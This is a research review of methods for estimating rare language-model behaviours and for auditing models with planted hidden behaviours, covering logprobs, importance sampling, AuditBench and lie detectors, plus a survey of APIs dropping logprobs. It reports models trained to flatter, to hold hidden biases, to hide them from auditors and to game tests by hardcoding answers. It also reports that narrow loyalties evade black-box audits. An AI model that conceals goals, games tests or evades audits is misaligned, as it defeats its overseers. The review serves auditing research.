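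*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that logprobs separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Four models without reasoning, among them GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. The AUROC of the logprobs ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100. On one benchmark, over 98% of the numbers Gemma 4 gave were 100.

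Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and let it either commit to it or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13 for the verbal scale.

Müller and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion about token probabilities. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, on seven datasets of science and maths questions. Many of the chat models put almost all their probability on one answer label, whether or not it was right. In long answers, stated confidence and two scores based on token probabilities were also poorly calibrated, and only agreement among samples was well calibrated.

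Kumaran mainly tested ranking, whereas Müller and colleagues tested calibration. Probabilities that are all close to one can still be in the right order, and an evaluator with some labelled questions can rescale them, as Kumaran did. An outsider with text-only access has trouble recovering that order, because it takes about 540 draws each for the difference between a 99% answer and a 99.9% answer to reach twice its standard error.

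Measuring agreement takes many more tokens than one pass with logprobs. On multiple-choice datasets, Müller and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately and drew ten responses each time, so 40 per question. Responses on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, averaged 2,403 tokens, so each question took about 96,000 tokens before the follow-up prompts. Ten samples of a short answer take far fewer tokens, and asking for a confidence rating adds only one short reply.

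Smaller comparisons give no clear winner. On 50 GPQA questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), the probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer. Stated confidence did best for deciding which answers to withhold, but all the differences were within wide margins of error. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal looks better can depend on the measure used, even when the answers stay the same.

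Evaluators can combine repeated sampling with stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the most common answer from four samples (32 on competition maths) and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. This method had an expected calibration error of 17.6 points on questions like those in the training data and 30.5 on other kinds. The paper's fine-tuning method reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points, but using it requires training access.

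The same paper gets a finer score from stated confidence by starting the number with "0." and reading the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. An outsider who can prefill the response can estimate the same expected value without logprobs by averaging 25 sampled digits, with a standard error below 0.1 in the confidence score.

Confidence stated in text is a weaker substitute for token probabilities when false alarms must be very rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models as detectors of unsafe content and hallucinations, with the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless cases triggered an alarm. Using stated confidence, the detectors caught an average of 15.5% of real cases with reasoning and 10% without. They caught more using token scores. One likely reason is that models repeat the same few numbers when stating their confidence, so there may be no threshold that flags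 exactly 1% of harmless cases.

No method handles confident, consistent errors well. If a model gives the same false answer every time, with a high probability, both the agreement between samples and the logprobs make the answer look reliable. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combined token and meaning-based signals because each misses errors that the other catches, but still found such errors hard to identify.

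### How many samples a rare output takes

If an output has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no occurrences in 3,000 samples can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million samples with no occurrences, and measuring such a rate to within 10% takes about 100 million, by the sample-size formula given earlier. At much lower rates, the sampled estimate is almost always zero, so, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

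Logprobs solve this problem for a specified string. The string's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, each given the text before it, and the model computes them all in one pass. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each make a string with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. But the service has to score text that the outsider supplies, not just text that the model writes. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI removed this ability from one of its models in 2023, two days before a conference accepted their paper. With top-k logprobs and prefilling, the outsider can score the string one token at a time, as long as each token is among the top k.

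Prefilling also lets an outsider measure the probability of some rare strings from text alone. Waiting for the ten-token string to appear would take 10 billion samples on average. If the outsider instead prefills the string's earlier tokens and samples only the next one, 9,000 draws at each of the ten positions, or 90,000 in total, give the string's probability to within about 10%. This stops working when any single token is very rare, as the first word of a harmful answer may be in a model that nearly always refuses.

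Most behaviours that evaluators care about can be produced by many different strings. A model can explain how to make a poison in many wordings, for example, and the probability of the behaviour is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of any one wording is a lower bound, which may be far below the total. So the evaluator still has to sample outputs and judge them, although logprobs can make the sampling much more efficient.

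### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use a small test to forecast rare behaviours in a large deployment. They compute each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a given behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

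Their score for a query with elicitation probability p is −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for the riskiest queries, this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in size, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

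Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and could read the probabilities of its models. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes a single pass through the model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. A simpler forecasting method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

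They also tested whether the method works with sampling, which would let outsiders use it with text alone. They drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The highest probabilities again roughly followed a straight line in many cases. The average error was a factor of 1.5, which makes the forecasts look better than they were because the probabilities were much larger here. In absolute terms, the average error was 0.17, compared with under 0.02 in the tests with one specific sentence. All the forecasts assume that the deployed model receives the same kind of queries as the test.

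### Making rare outputs more common

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single sample can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once at temperature zero. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

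To avoid so much sampling, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and weight each harmful answer by

p_target(answer) / p_unsafe(answer)

If the unsafe version gives an answer a probability of 1 in 100 and the target gives it 1 in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works for behaviours that can be worded in many ways, because a judge only has to recognise the harmful answers after they appear.

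This is probably the strongest argument for using logprobs to measure rare behaviour. An outsider could sample answers from another unsafe model, but calculating the importance weights requires the target's probability for each answer, which text-only access doesn't provide. Angell and colleagues' version also requires access to the target's parameters, though they suggest looking for one that requires only prefilling and output logits. The method could still miss harmful answers that the unsafe model rarely gives.

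Precise estimates for one prompt can also mislead. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the target model, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 with the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but copy promising partial answers. Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem to be heading towards the behaviour. The program replaces these two with 50 copies that split their combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and cuts the other 98 down to 50 that share 0.98. The program then continues each of the 100 answers separately. If five of the promising copies and none of the other answers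 end in the behaviour, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

They mostly use the model's activations to decide which partial answers are promising, and outsiders can't see those. But the estimate is unbiased however the program groups the answers, and they also tried a simple numerical score. An outsider with prefilling could therefore have a judge score the text so far and continue from copies of the partial answers, without logprobs. How many samples this would save depends on whether the early text helps predict the rest.

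Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a text-only method to measure how rarely prompts lead models to write extremely long replies. Their program uses a small open model to turn random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens. It sends 1,000 of these to the target model, keeps the 100 with the longest replies, and makes small changes to them to find 900 more prompts with replies at least as long. It then repeats this with a higher minimum length. Each completed round multiplies the estimated probability of such a prompt by 0.1, the share of prompts kept.

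For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the minimum reply length rose from 878 to 1,719 to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the prompts in the last round led to replies of 20,000 tokens or more. The estimated probability of a reply that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The program used 3,700 queries, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% from 1,900 queries.

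Eshra and colleagues stress that these aren't rates for real users, because the prompts are more or less random strings. Using a different small model to generate them changed some results by up to a factor of 100. The approach also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as length. If a model either reveals a password or doesn't, the program can't rank the failed prompts by how close they came.

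Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate still lower probabilities, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, by searching the space of a model's internal activations instead of its inputs. So far they have done this only for single tokens in models with one to four layers.

### What hidden reasoning does to logprobs

Reasoning models weaken the case for logprobs, because the final answer's logprob reflects only the one reasoning text the model wrote, not the sum given earlier over all possible reasoning texts. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) follows the answer's probability as the reasoning unfolds, averaging at each point over everything the model might still write, until no reasoning is left to average over. Turning reasoning off and reading the logprobs doesn't help, since *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes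 that the probability of an answer without thinking is a different quantity.

An evaluator can still combine logprobs with repeated runs. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) averages the answer's probability over several sampled reasoning texts instead of counting answers. How much this reduces variance depends on how uncertain the answer remains after the reasoning. Let q be the probability of the answer after one reasoning text, and P the average of q over all reasoning texts. With K runs, counting has a variance of P(1 − P)/K. Averaging the probabilities lowers the variance by the mean of q(1 − q), divided by K.

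Suppose the answer has a probability of 99% after half the reasoning texts and 1% after the other half. Over K runs, counting sampled answers has a variance of 0.25/K and averaging the probabilities from logprobs has a variance of 0.24/K, so averaging needs about 4% fewer runs for the same precision. If the probabilities are 80% and 20% instead, it needs 64% fewer.

Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settle on one option early and end with nearly all the probability on it, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 keep the probability more spread out. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence scores from token logprobs were above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and their calibration got worse as the reasoning went on.

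Reasoning may improve the calibration of stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary models, and that ordinary models improved when they copied the slow style of thinking. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) judged reasoning models poorly calibrated in general. The two results are compatible because ordinary models are poorly calibrated themselves. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence reflects commitment more than correctness also held for four reasoning models.

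Hidden reasoning rules out most of the shortcuts for measuring rare behaviours. If a model misbehaves only after one reasoning text in a million, the logprob of a harmful sentence after an ordinary reasoning text shows almost nothing about how often it misbehaves. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to reasoning models, but calculating the weights then requires the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. Copying partial answers requires continuing from partial reasoning, which outsiders can't do if they can't see or supply it. Eshra and colleagues' method still works, because it varies only the prompt and scores the result. If a behaviour either happens or doesn't, with no degrees to score, outsiders have to count complete runs. Müller and colleagues' reasoning models wrote an average of 4,194 tokens per GPQA response. At that length, 3,000 runs take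 about 13 million tokens, and three million runs take about 13 billion.

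## Experiments on finding hidden behaviours with and without access to a model's insides

Unlike someone measuring how often a model misbehaves, an auditor searching for hidden behaviours doesn't know what to look for. For example, a model might slant its advice only when a certain country comes up, and the auditor has to guess both the slant and the prompts that bring it out. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are a poor way to find such behaviours.

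### The case for looking inside

They argue that auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Auditors therefore pick prompts that seem relevant and miss behaviours with unusual triggers. They can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but they can't rule out failures with any finite number of queries unless they make further assumptions. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

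An auditor who can only send queries also can't tell which part of a system produced a response. If a chat service refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused it or a separate filter may have blocked it. Someone who got around the filter might find that the model would readily answer the request.

With more access, auditors can use three other kinds of technique, the first of which is stronger attacks. Auditors with gradients can work out which changes to an input would make a failure more likely, instead of searching by trial and error. Casper and colleagues point out that many attacks on closed models are indirect versions of gradient attacks, in which the attacker either estimates the gradient from many queries or finds an attack on an open model and tries it on the closed one. Auditors with access to activations can also change them directly, which can bring out a failure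 even if they haven't found the input that triggers it.

Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations, can provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for pandering to the user's politics. This result would probably be rare, because a capable model will nearly always represent what the user has just said.

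An auditor can use fine-tuning to reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training.

These steps need different kinds of access:

| What the auditor does | Least access needed |
| --- | --- |
| Tries prompts, or attacks that worked on another model | Text-only |
| Tests the model separately from its filters | Text-only, if the developer offers a version without filters |
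| Uses output probabilities to guide a search for inputs | Top-k or full-logit |
| Uses gradients to search for inputs | White-box |
| Reads or changes activations | White-box |
| Fine-tunes the model | Fine-tuning access, which a service can sell without releasing the weights |

Only one row of the table depends on output probabilities, so the table is mainly an argument for white-box access. Developers could provide that access without handing over the weights by running the auditor's procedures on their own servers.

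Casper and colleagues concede that some query-based attacks on language models are competitive, partly because gradients are harder to use on text, which comes in separate tokens. But an auditor with white-box access can still do everything a text-only auditor can, so more access can't worsen the best possible audit, though it can worsen a real one if the auditor spends limited time on an unhelpful tool.

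An early experiment supported their view. Three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the team that failed had only ordinary interface access. This is weak evidence that access to the weights helps, because only one team worked without them and the successful teams could also search the training data.

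### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained two versions on example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, half using only examples of good concealment and half using KTO, a method that also penalises examples of confessions.

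The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In the default configuration, it could set system prompts and chat with the target over several turns. Each of the other 12 configurations added one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to list ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target.

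| Extra tool | What the tool does | Successful runs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues raw text | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues a reply that has already begun | 51.6 |
| The same three without scaffolding | As above, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0 |
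| Petri | Gives the agent records of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | Changes the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3 |

"Scaffolded" means that another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results to the investigator. Without scaffolding, the same three kinds of access did no better than ordinary chat.

Honesty steering was one of five white-box tools, and another steered the model towards confessing. The other three were sparse autoencoders, which split the activations into features with readable labels; the logit lens, which turns activations from the middle of the network into token predictions; and activation oracles, which are models that describe activations in words. All five did worse overall than the three scaffolded tools.

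White-box tools helped on some models. On models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the success rate rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to an average of 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models that learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, white-box tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on average.

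The scaffolded tools' advantage also varied with how the models were trained. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Given its overall rate of 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. Raw-text completion is close to the format of the invented documents, which probably explains much of the difference. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had KTO training, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points.

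### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Some tools produced good evidence that didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

One explanation is that the agent used its tools too little or badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill, it often wrote openings the target would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helped because it made these decisions for the agent.

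Tools could also mislead the agent. Under honesty steering, the target often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. Sparse autoencoders picked up features about the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The same thing happened with text when Petri's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the agent mistook this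 for sycophancy.

Sometimes the evidence did help the agent. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the default agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Agents succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

### What AuditBench leaves open

AuditBench's configurations differ in more than their access to the model's insides. The sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles were always applied to the same 50 generic prompts, while the scaffolded text tools could generate new prompts and take hints from the agent. A fairer test would also let the agent send new prompts to the interpretability tools. These tools may improve, and a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might use them better.

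The agent also had no tool for gradient-based attacks or fine-tuning, so AuditBench doesn't test two of the three techniques in Casper and colleagues' argument. Fine-tuning looks promising. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that a restricted form of fine-tuning on a small, fixed dataset can bring out planted behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The researchers haven't yet compared it with other auditing methods.

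The behaviours in AuditBench's models are artificial. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces that researchers can read by comparing its activations with those of the original model. Real flaws may develop gradually from broad training and leave less obvious traces. AuditBench's models should therefore have been unusually easy targets for white-box tools, although none of the five tools compared activations before and after training. The document-trained models were also easy targets for text completion, so the artificial training probably helped both white-box and text-only methods.

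AuditBench also reports one flaw that its researchers hadn't planted. They used a model to scan the investigator's transcripts for anything unexpected, and found that some targets went on to write the user's reply after finishing their own. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts, nearly all from models trained with KTO. The researchers traced it to a bug in the training data, which they fixed before retraining the models. Text was enough to find this flaw, but the flaw was common, and finding its cause required the training data.

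The main limitation for outsiders is that the three best tools need more than an ordinary chat interface. Text completion needs raw-text input, user sampling needs control over the chat markers, and prefilling needs a service that allows it. Anthropic, for example, is phasing out raw-text input and supports prefilling on only some models. Without raw-text input or prefilling, an outsider's result would be closer to the default agent's 35.5%.

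That outsider could still use scaffolding to send 100 varied prompts through ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give the agent such a tool, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from special input access and how much from trying more prompts. It would be worth testing, because anyone with a chat interface could use one.

A more basic limit is that text-based methods cannot reveal a difference that never affects the answers an auditor collects. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals using two methods. In one, a language model read both models' answers, and in the other, the language model worked from sparse autoencoder features. The text method was competitive, and only the text method detected that one fine-tuned model wrote far shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.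 But neither method detected another model's hidden assumption that its users were women.

Text-based audits are likely to miss a hidden behaviour with a narrow trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that these audits missed a narrow planted loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did.

### Auditing clinical models through their scores

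Querying a model can work much better when it has few inputs and returns a number. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke. These were conventional statistical and machine-learning models with 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness.

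Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial and made three flawed copies of each. Each flawed copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a risk factor, or predicted a sudden jump in risk at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which ones had planted flaws. It could write code to send any patient data to the model, which returned the log-odds of the outcome, log(p / (1 − p)).

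Log-odds reveal much more than a yes-or-no prediction would. One kind of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a group of patients, so a patient whose risk should be 20% would get a prediction of about 8%. A model that returned only "survives" or "dies" would give this patient the same answer with or without the flaw. With log-odds, the auditor can change one input at a time and measure how much the prediction moves.

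Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Liu and Yang's purpose-built script found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw. Astra's prompt also named the three kinds, so the test doesn't show how well Astra would find a kind it hadn't been told about.

Astra's reports also contained many false alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the 1,132 problems Astra listed, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures were real but small jumps in the model's predictions, while 15% of the checkable problems were things the program couldn't find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without planted flaws. On the flawed models, however, it listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. A person checking the reports could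 therefore start at the top of each list and test each claim with further queries.

In the white-box condition, Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of only two neural networks and asked it to repeat the audit, which included writing a simpler model that imitates each network. The imitations explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores, compared with 94.7% when Astra could only query the networks. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison doesn't show whether access to the weights would help to find such flaws.

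Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), did test this, on simulated patients. They trained a small network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated the risk for this group. With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the group in all three runs with the weights and in all three with only the network's predictions. With the weights in its prompt but no such tool, it succeeded in two of three runs at best. Access to weights also made no measurable difference when Astra described networks with up to 38,401 weights.

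The two studies suggest that, for clinical models, the ability to run many calculations matters more than access to weights. They provide little evidence about language models, because clinical models have few inputs, most of them yes-or-no facts. An auditor can therefore explore a clinical model's behaviour systematically, and Casper and colleagues' point about the number of possible inputs applies much less.

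### What logprobs add

None of these experiments shows what logprobs would add to text-only access. AuditBench compares text with activations, and Liu and Yang compare numerical scores with weights. A lie-detection study by Goyal and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of logprobs.

Four open language models judged whether a statement was true, after an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. Small neural networks were then trained on the transcripts to recognise the lies. The detectors' input was first the question and reply, then also eight numbers summarising the reply's logprobs, and then activations from the model's hidden layers. The table gives the detectors' AUROC (0.5 is chance) after training on 3,000 transcripts.

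| Model | Text | Text and logprobs | Also one hidden layer | Also all six hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Mean | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

Logprobs raised the mean by 0.04, and the hidden layer closest to the output raised it further, by almost twice as much. The gain from logprobs ranged from 0.007 for Gemma to 0.085 for Mistral. On average, a detector with logprobs and 1,000 transcripts (0.871) did slightly better than one with text alone and 3,000 (0.863), so logprobs can partly replace data. They couldn't replace activations, because a detector with one hidden layer did better with 100 transcripts (0.924) than a detector with logprobs did with 3,000.

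These figures may overstate what logprobs add for a good auditor. The detector saw the text only as a compressed count of its tokens, so it couldn't check facts or follow an argument. In this dataset, a lie is a wrong answer to a question that the model otherwise answers correctly. An auditor with only text could catch many such lies by asking the question again without the instruction to deceive, or by looking up the answer.

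The value of hidden layers also depended on the kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the same detectors on multiple-choice questions from users who stated a harmful aim, where a lie meant choosing a different letter from the one the model normally gave. For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.53 with text, 0.76 with logprobs and 0.74 with all the hidden layers. For Llama it was 0.41, 0.57 and 0.49, and Mistral's results were similar to Llama's. Logprobs helped more than activations, but for Llama and Mistral they were still not much better than guessing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that eight general numbers work better on new kinds of lie than detailed activations, which can make the detector fit its training examples too closely.

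In another experiment, they audited small classifiers whose developer sometimes reported the answer to a different input. Detectors that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing. Adding the classifier's numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding its hidden layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

All these detectors work on replies the auditor already has. They don't find the prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour, which is the harder part in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and agent, so other researchers could add a tool that returns logprobs and directly measure the difference it makes.

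One promising tool for such a test is logit-diff amplification, which *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses to make rare failures common enough to observe. It compares a model M with a fine-tuned version N and samples from

log P(i) = (1 + α) log p_M(i) − α log p_N(i) − log Z

This is the product rule with a negative weight, applied to two models instead of two prompts. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced the probability of a harmful token from 1% in M to 0.1% in N. The formula raises it to about 9% with α = 1 and to about 51% with α = 2. The auditor can swap the two models to look for a behaviour that fine-tuning has added.

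The method needs no activations or gradients, but it needs logprobs from both models for the same text, and logprobs for rare tokens are hard to estimate by sampling. Developers can run it on their own models. *Diff Mining* (2026), which uses logit differences to infer the purpose of a model's fine-tuning, cites a section on amplification in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outsider would need a service that offers both models and returns their logprobs.

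*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes an audit that needs the probability of an answer the auditor chooses. On closed models, the researchers could run only a weaker version, which compared "yes" and "no" among the top logprobs for the first token. This version worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the other closed services they tried either rejected requests for logprobs or returned answers without usable ones.

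## What commercial services return, and why some stopped returning probabilities

The services that rejected requests for logprobs in that audit were part of a wider pattern. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offered no logprobs on their newest flagship models, and developers reported the same of Google's Gemini 3 models. Some hosts of open-weight models still return them.

The table below draws on documentation from OpenAI (*Using GPT-6* and *Create chat completion*), Anthropic (*OpenAI SDK compatibility*) and xAI (*Chat Completions*). The row for Google relies on error messages that developers posted in its forum, and the last row relies on a test reported in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

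| Service | Logprobs? | Most tokens per position | Models | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Only with reasoning off | 20 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can turn it off; GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models can't | Documentation, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | No | None | All Claude models | Documentation, November 2026 |
| xAI | On older models only | 8 | Models before grok-4.20 | Documentation, October 2026 |
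| Google | Not on Gemini 3 models | At least 5 while it worked | Failed on Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash; worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undated forum posts |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Some | 5 at Fireworks, 20 at most others | Some Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models | Test through OpenRouter, 2025 |

OpenAI requires developers to drop any request for logprobs unless they set reasoning effort to "none". This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI notes in its guide to reasoning models that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject that value, so under the same rule they would be unable to return logprobs.

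Anthropic's page describes an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software but ignores any request for logprobs and always leaves that field of the response empty. The page mentions several features that work only in Anthropic's own interface, and logprobs aren't among them. xAI's newer models also ignore the request without returning an error, so a program has to check whether the response contains logprobs.

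In xAI's case this was a withdrawal. When Chauvin and colleagues ran their test, every xAI model they could reach returned logprobs.

They ran it through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and counted each pairing of a model with a provider as one endpoint. Of 813 endpoints, 710 answered a one-letter prompt, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs on request. Many of the other 103 were only limiting traffic at the time, so the share among all 813 could be from 20% to 33%. The count gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one, so it doesn't show how much use comes with logprobs. Providers may also allow less through OpenRouter than directly. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own interface.

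### A patchy withdrawal

OpenAI's restriction predates GPT-6. By July 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logprobs as unsupported on reasoning models. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes using GPT-4o's logprobs to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents, and having to stop after moving to GPT-5 mini.

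With reasoning turned off, some later models returned logprobs, but not reliably. In tests that developers posted by the end of March 2026 under *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned up to five tokens per position. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error. In another post, GPT-5.4 returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The chosen token's logprob alone is of little use for merging, which needs the alternatives. A developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* (January 2026) that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for plain text but an empty list when the reply had to follow a fixed format.

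These server errors look more like faults than decisions. When OpenAI refuses a request for logprobs on purpose, it returns an error message explaining that reasoning models don't support them.

Google's change looks more deliberate. One developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been getting logprobs from previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until both began, on the same day, to return an error that the model didn't support them. A second developer there had trouble with Gemini 2.5 as well, though that may have been temporary. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Someone replied that this was "WAI" ("working as intended") but gave no reason.

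### Temperature went too

Some services have also restricted controls besides logprobs. OpenAI also tells developers to remove temperature and top_p (which excludes the least likely tokens) when reasoning is on. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards, when used through the interface described above, reject any temperature below 1, treat higher values as 1, and accept only 0.99 for top_p.

As a result, outsiders can no longer set the temperature to zero to see the most likely token, or raise it to make rare ones appear more often.

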